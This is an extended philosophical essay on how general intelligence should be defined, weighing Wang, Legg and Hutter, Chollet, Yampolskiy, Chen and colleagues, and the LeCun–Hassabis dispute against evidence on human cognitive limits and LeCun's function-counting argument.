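Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limits, they argue, a definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computer could overcome the limits, it would be odd to call the immensely powerful machines built with it unintelligent. They also give the example of a rat with human abilities and a smaller brain.

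Wang's conditions exclude many finite systems because they require a way of coping with insufficient knowledge and resources. A calculator has limits, but it never has to choose between tasks or deal with an unexpected request.

The argument about powerful computers is stronger. It would be strange to say that NARS became less intelligent if engineers ran it on a processor a million times as fast. Wang can reply that people would give it harder tasks, since there is no upper limit on what they can ask of an open system. But a machine with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, would have sufficient resources for every task and would fall outside the definition. It would still have to learn about its environment, and most people would call it intelligent if it could learn so much. Wang answers in *Intelligence under restriction* that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different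 properties, whichever better deserves to be called intelligent.

The rat is partly a problem for Wang too. Another of his online chapters, *Intelligence defined*, ranks one system above another if it uses its resources more efficiently and is otherwise equal, which would make the rat more intelligent than the human. Whether this is absurd depends on the resource. We don't give people credit for having small brains, but we do call a pupil bright for solving the same problems in half the time. Wang observes that all known tests of intelligence have an explicit or implicit time limit. The rat is therefore a good argument against counting brain size, but it doesn't show that a definition should ignore time.

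Wang also claims that a limited system need not come closer to the ideal as its resources grow. This is correct, but whether a system does so depends on its design. A hiker in thick fog who always walks uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, however much time is left to find the highest one. But a chess program that searches one move deeper whenever it has time would eventually play perfectly.

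The claim matters most to designers who start with an ideal system and cut it down to fit a real machine. A procedure that gives the best answers when time is unlimited can be the wrong choice when time is short, as the comparison of the five-second and seven-second procedures showed. This supports Wang against anyone who hopes to build a useful machine by approximating AIXI. It doesn't count against bounded optimality, which favours the quicker procedure for the same reason.

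One of Wang's objections to AIXI rests on the mistaken claim that, in Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. Their environments respond to everything the agent has done, so an agent that climbs a slide is at the top afterwards. Only the rule that determines the responses stays the same. Wang is more convincing in questioning their evidence that the world is computable. That evidence comes from the laws of physics, which are descriptions of the world and can leave things out.

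Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition and does not call it wrong, but thinks it is too far from the ordinary meaning of intelligence and offers too little help to people who build machines. Legg and Hutter want to place every agent on a scale, so they can ignore how an agent reaches its decisions. Wang wants to know how to design an agent that never has enough time, and a definition that ignores time leaves out the main difficulty of that task.

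### The 2020 symposium

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article and, in 2020, a set of commentaries on it. Some commentators agreed that Wang's definition captures a central part of intelligence. Their agreement is some evidence that the definition meets the criterion of similarity, but a definition can meet that criterion without being exact or fruitful.

The computer scientist Peter Stone doubts that Wang's definition is exact. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) points out that a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources", and that "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks. Stone accepts the definition as one among many but not as the definition of the field, which Stone thinks benefits from having several. Wang largely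 allows for this, saying that each working definition has its own value. They disagree more about whether the different projects belong in one field. Wang thinks the projects share the name "AI" mainly for historical reasons, and Stone thinks this goes too far.

Kristinn Thórisson, one of the symposium's editors, wrote the most favourable commentary, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020). Thórisson calls the definition the most important yet proposed because it captures the ability to deal with new situations. Even a short walk through a city involves more combinations of events than anyone could list in advance, so an agent must work out what to do as it goes. But Thórisson finds "adaptation" too loose a word, since sand also adapts to the shape of a bucket, and proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation" instead. This means that an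 intelligent system must be able to adapt within whatever constraints it or someone else chooses to add, such as washing the dishes without breaking any, or before noon.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with shortage is a mark of intelligence but suggest that the definition excludes two kinds of intelligent agent. "Resilient Experts" have so much knowledge, and so many ways of solving each problem, that they never run short. Bees are a partial example, because they can nearly always find their way using landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements. "Fragile Geniuses" achieve remarkable things but cope badly with shortage and uncertainty, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin add that most people today are fragile in this sense,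 because they would struggle to survive without their culture's knowledge and technology.

Neither case is a clear counterexample. Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, and an expert can keep the capacity to learn without needing it at the moment. A doctor who recognises every disease on the ward will still study a new one when it appears. Only an expert who could no longer learn anything would fall outside the definition, and it is less obvious that such an expert is intelligent. Nobody knows a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer also works with insufficient knowledge. The composer does adapt, though only in a narrow area.

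### The learner who never succeeds

Crosby and Shevlin's main proposal is that success at tasks should play a larger part in the definition, and it does not depend on these examples. If adaptation requires only an attempt, a system that always tries to learn but never succeeds might count as intelligent.

One player in the coin game tallies the results and guesses whatever has come up least often. When each coin lands heads nine times in ten, this player will settle on guessing no heads and earn an average of one cent a round. A player who never learns and always guesses one head earns 18 cents. The first player has a limited memory, answers in time and changes its behaviour with experience.

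Wang can exclude this player, because its tally gives it no reason to guess as it does, and relative rationality requires the best use of past experience. A player who needs a million rounds to notice that the coins are biased is harder to exclude, because it may be using its experience as well as its tiny memory allows. Wang would probably call it intelligent to a very low degree. *Intelligence defined* measures the degree by rank, so a system that is more intelligent than six of ten comparable systems scores 0.6. But a system could rank high among incompetent systems without being able to do anything useful.

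Wang later proposed a way to include performance when measuring intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes *S*(*t*) for a system's skill at time *t* and *S*′(*t*) for the rate at which that skill changes, and argues that intelligence is closer to the rate. Suppose one program scores 90 out of 100 on a test every month, while another improves from 20 to 50 in one month. Only the second program is learning, even though it is less skilled. A system that never improves has a rate of zero, like a calculator, so the learner who never succeeds would no longer get credit for trying.

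The rate of improvement also has problems as a measure of intelligence. A system that already scores 100 cannot improve on the same test, so it looks as unintelligent as a calculator unless the examiner keeps setting new kinds of task. The rate also depends on how the test is scored, since improving from 20 to 50 may be much easier than improving from 90 to 95. And if the environment suddenly changes, a good learner's skill may fall even though Wang's original definition would still count its adjustments as adaptive, so the rate is a fair measure only while the environment is fairly stable. Wang recommends using many varied tests and comparing systems with each other, and doesn't expect any single test to be decisive.

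The AI researcher François Chollet, who also commented in the symposium, had already proposed a definition that combines learning with success. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, so a system that acquires no skill scores zero. Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, which means that a high score alone is little evidence of how well the system generalises. His measure therefore takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

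Wang sees some overlap between the two definitions but considers Chollet's test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, too specialised for NARS. A larger difference is that Chollet's definition treats a system as less intelligent if it needs more prior knowledge and experience, but leaves out computing time. It therefore covers a shortage of knowledge better than a shortage of resources.

Another wording that Wang has published partly meets the objection. *Intelligence defined* defines intelligence as a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources", which someone who never achieves any goals lacks. This version keeps all three of Wang's conditions and still requires neither universal competence nor optimal decisions, but it doesn't specify how many goals a system must achieve, or how difficult they must be, for its intelligence to count as general.

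## The argument from human limits

A more popular way than Wang's to reject the two ideals is to point out that people don't meet them either. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. No human is competent at every task, and no human always makes the best decision.
3. Therefore general intelligence requires neither universal competence nor optimality.

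The main recent statement of this argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They answer yes, and begin by rejecting four supposed requirements for general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for their university, gives their reasons. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty. It doesn't require universality, because no individual can do every cognitive task, and humans can't control eight arms independently as an octopus does. It doesn't require similarity to humans, because the brain is only one possible design for a mind. And it doesn't require surpassing humans, because that would be superintelligence.

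The argument is valid, because a single person who has general intelligence but isn't competent at everything shows that general intelligence doesn't require universal competence. But the conclusion is about competence, not the ability to learn, so Hassabis could accept the argument and still hold that a general system can learn anything computable. To refute that view, a critic would have to show that there are things no human could ever learn.

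### Do humans have general intelligence?

Chen and colleagues assume without argument that humans have general intelligence. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their view that humans are "paradigm examples" of it, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. Some people, including LeCun, deny that anyone has general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call this position coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse".

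In the discussion below that post, Kenny Easwaran calls this assumption the important step. Easwaran is not convinced that Turing would have shared it, as Chen and colleagues think. Turing described a universal machine, which can compute whatever any other machine of its kind can, but it isn't clear that he would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence includes acting quickly enough, the imitation could be far less intelligent than the original.

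Choosing humans as the standard example makes the first premise true almost by definition. The choice is a reasonable way to fix the meaning of an everyday word, and it matches Gubrud's original use of "artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival the human brain. But it doesn't show that the human standard is the most useful for every purpose. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale on which humans are one point among many, so they had reason to define intelligence without mentioning humans.

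The first premise also depends on what "a human" means. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They point out that "a human" could mean an individual, the best expert at each task, or a composite person who is competent at everything. The argument works only if the standard is an individual, because no actual person meets either of the other two standards. Under those, no person would have general intelligence and the premise would be false.

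### How limited people are

Nobody seriously disputes that every person fails at something, but measurements show how large the limits are and that even champions have them.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count the different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Random letters carry more information each, but typists copy them much more slowly.

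Slow fingers are not the main cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In one record performance, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It could have been in any of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory experiments, games and memory contests:

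| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing quickly between responses in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

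Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, and some activities in the table run at three to five times that rate. Part of the spread comes from how the rates are estimated. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of a conversation is to a listener who has followed it so far. This gave about 13 bits per second for spoken English instead of 39, because context makes many words easy to predict.

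The estimate also leaves out much of what the nervous system does. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of this. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Case Western Reserve University (2025) reports that Sauerbrei nonetheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". Deliberate thought matters most for the argument about general intelligence.

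Human working memory is also limited. *Artificial Stupidity* cites George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven concepts in mind at once, give or take two. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method involves twenty digits and a hundred small multiplications, whose results must also be stored. Some people have trained themselves to recite 100,000 digits of π, but they use special techniques to store the digits in long-term memory.

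People also plan only a few steps ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. The researchers built a computer model that searches through possible continuations, drops unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, and they fitted it to each player's choices. When 40 people played each other, the model predicted about 41% of their moves, far more than chance. It also predicted their choices better than a model that always made an objectively correct move, which is direct evidence that the players often did not.

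The best match came from models that looked four to six moves ahead, though the exact depth depends on the model, and players' own accounts suggest a lower number. The model also plans later moves much more loosely than the first few. In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against a computer and improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

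Chess masters may not look much further. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that classical studies found top players looked an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead, although one study found 13.8 for grandmasters. Their own experiment suggests that people often plan only as far as they need to. They analysed 65 people's attempts to collect all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. People's first attempts most often resembled those of a program that planned only as far ahead as the puzzle required.

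A defender of bounded optimality could therefore argue that short plans are the best use of a limited brain. This defence is harder to apply to a route-finding experiment that Chollet describes in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that keeps choosing the farthest point. The rule needs very little memory or calculation, so a lack of either can't fully explain why people did worse. Inexperience may also have contributed, since most of them had presumably never needed to find a longest route.

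### Yampolskiy's opposite conclusion

Someone who is sure that general intelligence requires universality can accept all this evidence and conclude that humans don't have general intelligence. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) draws this conclusion in *Human ≠ AGI*. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some other agent can learn and no human can is enough to show that humans are not general.

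Yampolskiy offers several candidates, all of which narrow AI or other computer systems could already do in 2020:

- estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their speech, their DNA or a picture of their ear
- working out a password from the sound of typing
- using a light bulb or a hard drive as a microphone
- telling people's sex, age and smoking status from images of the retina.

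Another example is that humans can't learn to speak animal "languages". In a 2021 version of the paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that, since dogs can smell odours that we can't, it should not surprise us if there are also thoughts that we can't think.

Yampolskiy's examples alone don't provide the promised proof that humans are not general. They show that machines do these things and people don't, but not that no person could learn to. Few people have spent years trying to guess passwords from typing sounds. Yampolskiy says only that humans without computers are "unlikely" to learn such skills, and concludes conditionally that if the tasks are impossible for every human, then humans are not general.

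Yampolskiy also suggests a better way to complete the proof, which is to estimate how fast a person takes in information and find a task that would take more than 120 years. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 38 billion bits, or 4.7 gigabytes, in 120 years. No one could memorise a random string of digits longer than that, although a cheap memory stick can store one. Even at 50 bits per second, the limit would be only about 24 gigabytes. This establishes that humans can't learn everything that some machine could.

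But the same reasoning applies to every machine with a finite memory. Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence leads to a similar result without relying on memory, because a different predictor could have that sequence built in. So no computable agent can learn everything that other agents can. Yampolskiy at one point limits the requirement to whatever is "efficiently learnable", but this doesn't help much, because a reasonably fast program can generate the sequence that defeats a fast predictor. By this definition, neither humans nor any AI that anyone could build is general.

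Whether humans are general is therefore mostly a matter of definition. Yampolskiy and Chen could agree on every fact about what people can and can't learn and still disagree about whether to call them general. Chollet's terms, which Yampolskiy quotes, avoid the problem. "Generality" is the ability to handle the range of tasks within human experience, and "universality" is the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. In these terms, humans have a good deal of generality but no universality.

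Choosing a definition is a mistake only when someone draws factual conclusions from it. Yampolskiy defines AGI as the ability to learn anything learnable and infers that AGI and superintelligence are the same. He concludes that the debate about how quickly one would lead to the other is settled "from definitions" in favour of a sudden jump. But a definition can't determine how long it will take to go from a machine with human abilities to a much better one.

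### People with tools and institutions

All the measurements above concern individuals with little or no equipment. With a pencil and paper, almost anyone who knows the method can multiply two ten-digit numbers. Paper removes the limit set by working memory, and in principle a patient person with enough of it can carry out any computation a computer can. Time is then the main obstacle. A person working at one step per second would need about 32 years to complete the billion steps that a processor can carry out in one second.

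Much of what people achieve also depends on other people. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, from the University of Western Australia, calls this collective capacity the foundation of human intelligence. Yampolskiy thinks an AI that combined all the narrow AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems, but concedes that it might not outperform humanity as a whole.

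The conclusion that general intelligence requires neither universality nor optimality holds whether the standard example is one adult or all of humanity. A university or a whole civilisation can do far more than one person, but neither is competent at everything or always makes the best decision. Even with all their computers, their members can't determine for every program whether it will stop.

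The comparison does matter when someone asks whether a machine has reached the human level. If "humans" includes humans with computers, they can run the retina program themselves, and Yampolskiy's examples are no longer things humans cannot do. But if the computer is the AI under test, the humans get credit for everything the AI can do. Excluding all tools would be unfair to the humans, because a language model has learned from far more writing than any individual could read.

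A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, accuses Chen and colleagues of using whichever comparison suits them. Chen and colleagues say it would be unfair to demand expertise in every field because no human has it. The commenter objects that the machine has memory, data and energy that no human has, and expects that a person with the same resources would do at least as well. The commenter says that counting the machine's results as human-level intelligence is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

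A similar complaint is that children learn concepts from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but whether it is true of intelligence depends on the definition. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, so by his definition the player who took one year was more intelligent, if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard.

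### From people to language models

The argument from human limits shows only what general intelligence does not require. To conclude that language models have it, Chen and colleagues need two further premises:

4. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have sufficient breadth and depth, with clear cases such as humans showing what is sufficient.
5. Current language models have sufficient breadth and depth.

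Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in each. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of text conversations. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that leading models had reached the lower two tiers. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so they may have begun to reach the highest.

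Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had reached the same conclusion earlier. It compares language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine. The comparison illustrates how a system can be general without being very good. But nobody has a test for general intelligence as definite as the reason engineers had for calling ENIAC general-purpose, which was that it could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, a combination its predecessors lacked.

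Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on standard tests are not enough. They cite research on medical AI in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, but became unreliable when researchers slightly changed the questions.

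Their history is partly right. Goertzel did stress transfer to unfamiliar situations. But the Legg-Hutter score, which they also cite, doesn't require robustness, because an agent can fail in many environments and still score well.

The argument about reliability is stronger. Suppose two assistants each make mistakes in 5% of their work. One errs only on the hardest jobs and usually warns the client. The other errs at random, sometimes on very easy jobs, and is always confident. Only the first is easy to rely on. Chen and colleagues defend language models' false statements by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. This shows that making errors doesn't rule out general intelligence, but it doesn't answer the complaint that models make different errors from people, and make them where nobody expects them.

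Quattrociocchi and colleagues report an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of the same news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

Brittleness can be evidence that a model lacks breadth. If a model diagnoses a disease from the usual description but fails when someone rewords it, the model has learned less medicine than its test score suggests. So a critic can agree that general intelligence doesn't require perfection and still deny that a model's abilities are broad enough. The strength of this objection depends on the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that AI struggled with long tasks and that its solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined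 existing techniques. Those remarks described the systems of early 2026 and are out of date for later ones.

### Replies from philosophers

Some philosophers doubt that behaviour could ever be enough evidence of intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its answers there would perform as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have human brains, which is relevant evidence. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after hearing that someone has been making convincing imitations.

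The lookup table would be larger than the visible universe. This doesn't affect Maudlin's point that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it makes it less likely that a given system is only looking up its answers. No real system can store a reply to everything, so one that handles a great many new problems must be doing something else. This doesn't prove that the system is intelligent, but it weakens the comparison with the table.

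Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, this is enough to explain what the models do without assuming any intelligence. But engineers can know what a system was trained to do without knowing how it does it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's reasoning would also imply that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the mechanisms of the brain.

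Daniel Story objects that the definition of general intelligence changes partway through the *Nature* article. At first it is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics say some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of humans, since people would regard a disembodied alien that communicated by radio as intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would lack general intelligence by the original definition if controlling a body is one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues could leave movement off the list, but they would then need a reason that doesn't depend on what language models are bad at.

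Will Conner makes a similar objection about goals. A generally intelligent system, he suggests, may have to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when someone asked it a question. Conner would expect much more argument than this from a student. He also objects to the disembodied alien example, because people's willingness to call the alien intelligent doesn't show that its intelligence is general.

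### How much is sufficient?

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, asks how anyone could check whether a model's abilities have "sufficient breadth and depth". In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) also argues that the evidence is circular, because developers design language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests measure. Developers do optimise models for conversation and for popular tests, so results on those are weaker evidence than they seem. Success on a problem that nobody had solved when the model was built does not have this weakness.

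Chen and colleagues admit that they give no exact threshold, but argue that any precise line would be arbitrary and that we can recognise clear cases without one. Ordinary language supports them, since we can tell that some men are bald and others are not without knowing how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. In the Leiter Reports thread, one commenter compares intelligence to Wittgenstein's example of games, which share no single defining feature, and concludes that the concept of intelligence is incoherent. Another replies that intelligence is a cluster concept, which applies when enough of a group of features are present, and that such concepts are usable.

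Vagueness causes more trouble when a case is unlike the clear ones. A system might score at the 99th percentile of adults on seven of Burnell and colleagues' ten cognitive faculties and at the 5th percentile on the other three. Its average percentile would be about 71, well above the 50 of someone exactly in the middle on all ten, but its weakest faculties would be far below that person's. Whether the system is broad enough depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses, and the fact that an ordinary adult is a clear case of general intelligence doesn't settle that.

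David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares the gaps in language models to the effects of brain disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think that people with such deficits lack general intelligence. If he is right, a serious weakness in one faculty isn't enough to disqualify a machine either. But this doesn't determine how many such weaknesses a system can have and still be generally intelligent. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that current AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

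## Whether human intelligence is general or specialized

The argument from human limits depends on people having general intelligence. Yann LeCun denies that they do, while Demis Hassabis thinks they plainly do. The two argued about it publicly at the end of 2025.

### The exchange of December 2025

The argument began with The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview released on 15 December. LeCun said there was "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reports. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess. Playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible continuations, and the brain lacks the speed and memory to do it.

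Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and, unlike LeCun, took chess as evidence of this. He acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, may not play optimally with finite memory and limited time. But he found it incredible that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, and that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

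Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. But he said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the case at length. They conceded less than he had, calling it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete.

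### What evolution prepared people for

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun argues that human intelligence is not general. He describes it as whatever evolved because it helped us survive. If it were general, he argues, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which people find easy, is harder for computers than chess, which people find hard. They attribute this to evolution, which made walking feel effortless because our ancestors needed to walk, but not to play chess, to survive. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is.

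People also can't easily notice what they are missing. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, quotes a lecture in which LeCun said that all the problems we can imagine "are problems we can fathom or imagine". As worded, this is a tautology, but LeCun has a fair point about sampling. Someone who counted only the conversations they could follow would conclude that they understood every language. Still, we do know about some of our blind spots. For example, bats find their way by echoes and software can identify a smoker from a picture of the retina, and we can do neither unaided.

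Chess is weaker evidence that human intelligence is specialized than Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues suggest. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not difficult to write a program that beats him. By that test, every chess program becomes bad once a stronger one appears. The example is also about skill at chess rather than the range of things people can learn. People have no evolved instinct for chess, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon.

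Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people are excellent at adapting, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", and they deny that people can reach a high level at many tasks outside it. It is hard to say where that range ends. No one evolved to write software or design chemical plants. Those tasks might fall inside the range because they draw on older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning, but then the range is so wide that calling human intelligence specialised is uninformative. If they fall outside it, people adapt well beyond what evolution prepared them for.

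They also argue that people reason in a circle when they define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it. That objection is reasonable against Chen and colleagues, who chose humans as their standard example, but it doesn't apply to someone who gives the same list of unfamiliar tasks to a human, a chimpanzee and a chess program and counts how many each can learn.

A middle position appears in the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suggests that people have a general ability to acquire skills, but that it works well only when they can translate the new subject into a form that the brain handles natively. A simple game shows what this could mean. Two players take turns to pick numbers from 1 to 9, never the same one twice, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Most people have to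 think hard about it. But the numbers fit on a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

No other three numbers add up to 15, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. A computer that stores the winning triples handles both versions in the same way. People find the drawn version far easier because they can see the lines at a glance. This difference is a sign of specialisation, but people's ability to find the grid, and so turn a hard problem into an easy one, is also a sign of generality.

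### Counting functions

LeCun's other main argument is a piece of counting, which he calls "quasi-mathematical". Take a task that gives a yes or no answer to a pattern of yes-or-no inputs. Three inputs can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A function assigns an answer to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. One of them is "at least two inputs are on". In general, *n* inputs allow 2^(2^*n*) functions, and the number grows extraordinarily fast:

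| Inputs | Patterns | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The last row is LeCun's case. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an interview with Lex Fridman, he says that about a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and treats each fibre as either active or inactive. Recognising something by sight is then a function of a million inputs. (He gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of input patterns. The number of functions is much larger, which strengthens his argument.) He concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions and that we are "ridiculously specialized".

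The human brain can certainly compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections, a common rough estimate, and each can be described in 32 bits. A complete description then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. But there are about 2^(4.5 × 10¹⁵) functions from just 52 binary inputs to one binary output.

But everything else can also represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Storing one arbitrary function of 64 binary inputs, such as the pixels of an eight-by-eight black-and-white picture, would take a computer 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 2.3 million terabytes. For a million inputs, the number of bits has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. For a fruit fly, a person and a computer the size of a galaxy, the fraction is so small that no one could write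 enough decimal places to distinguish it from zero. Since this is true of all three, it is no evidence that people are especially narrow.

Nearly all of the functions it includes are also structureless, meaning that, like random strings, they have no description much shorter than their full list of answers. Nobody could state such a task, let alone want it done. LeCun himself told Manyika that by any measure of complexity "almost everything is random", and his account of why neural networks work depends on this. *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, notes on one of his lectures, explains that a network with two layers can compute any function of this kind, but often inefficiently. Networks with many layers do better, probably because the world is built out of parts. For example, edges form corners, corners form larger shapes, and those form objects. A network that exploits this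 structure gives up functions that nobody has a use for.

Most of the functions differ only on patterns that no eye will ever receive. Two functions that both answer yes to every picture of a cat, but differ on one pattern of static, count as two different tasks. A person who never slept and saw 30 images a second for 80 years would see about 76 billion images. There are 2^(76 billion) ways to answer yes or no to all of them, which is far fewer than the number of possible brains. So if the count covers only what a person will see, it no longer rules out a brain that could give any set of answers. This doesn't show that a person could learn any set of answers. At roughly 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour, a person could not memorise 30 arbitrary yes-or-no answers every second.

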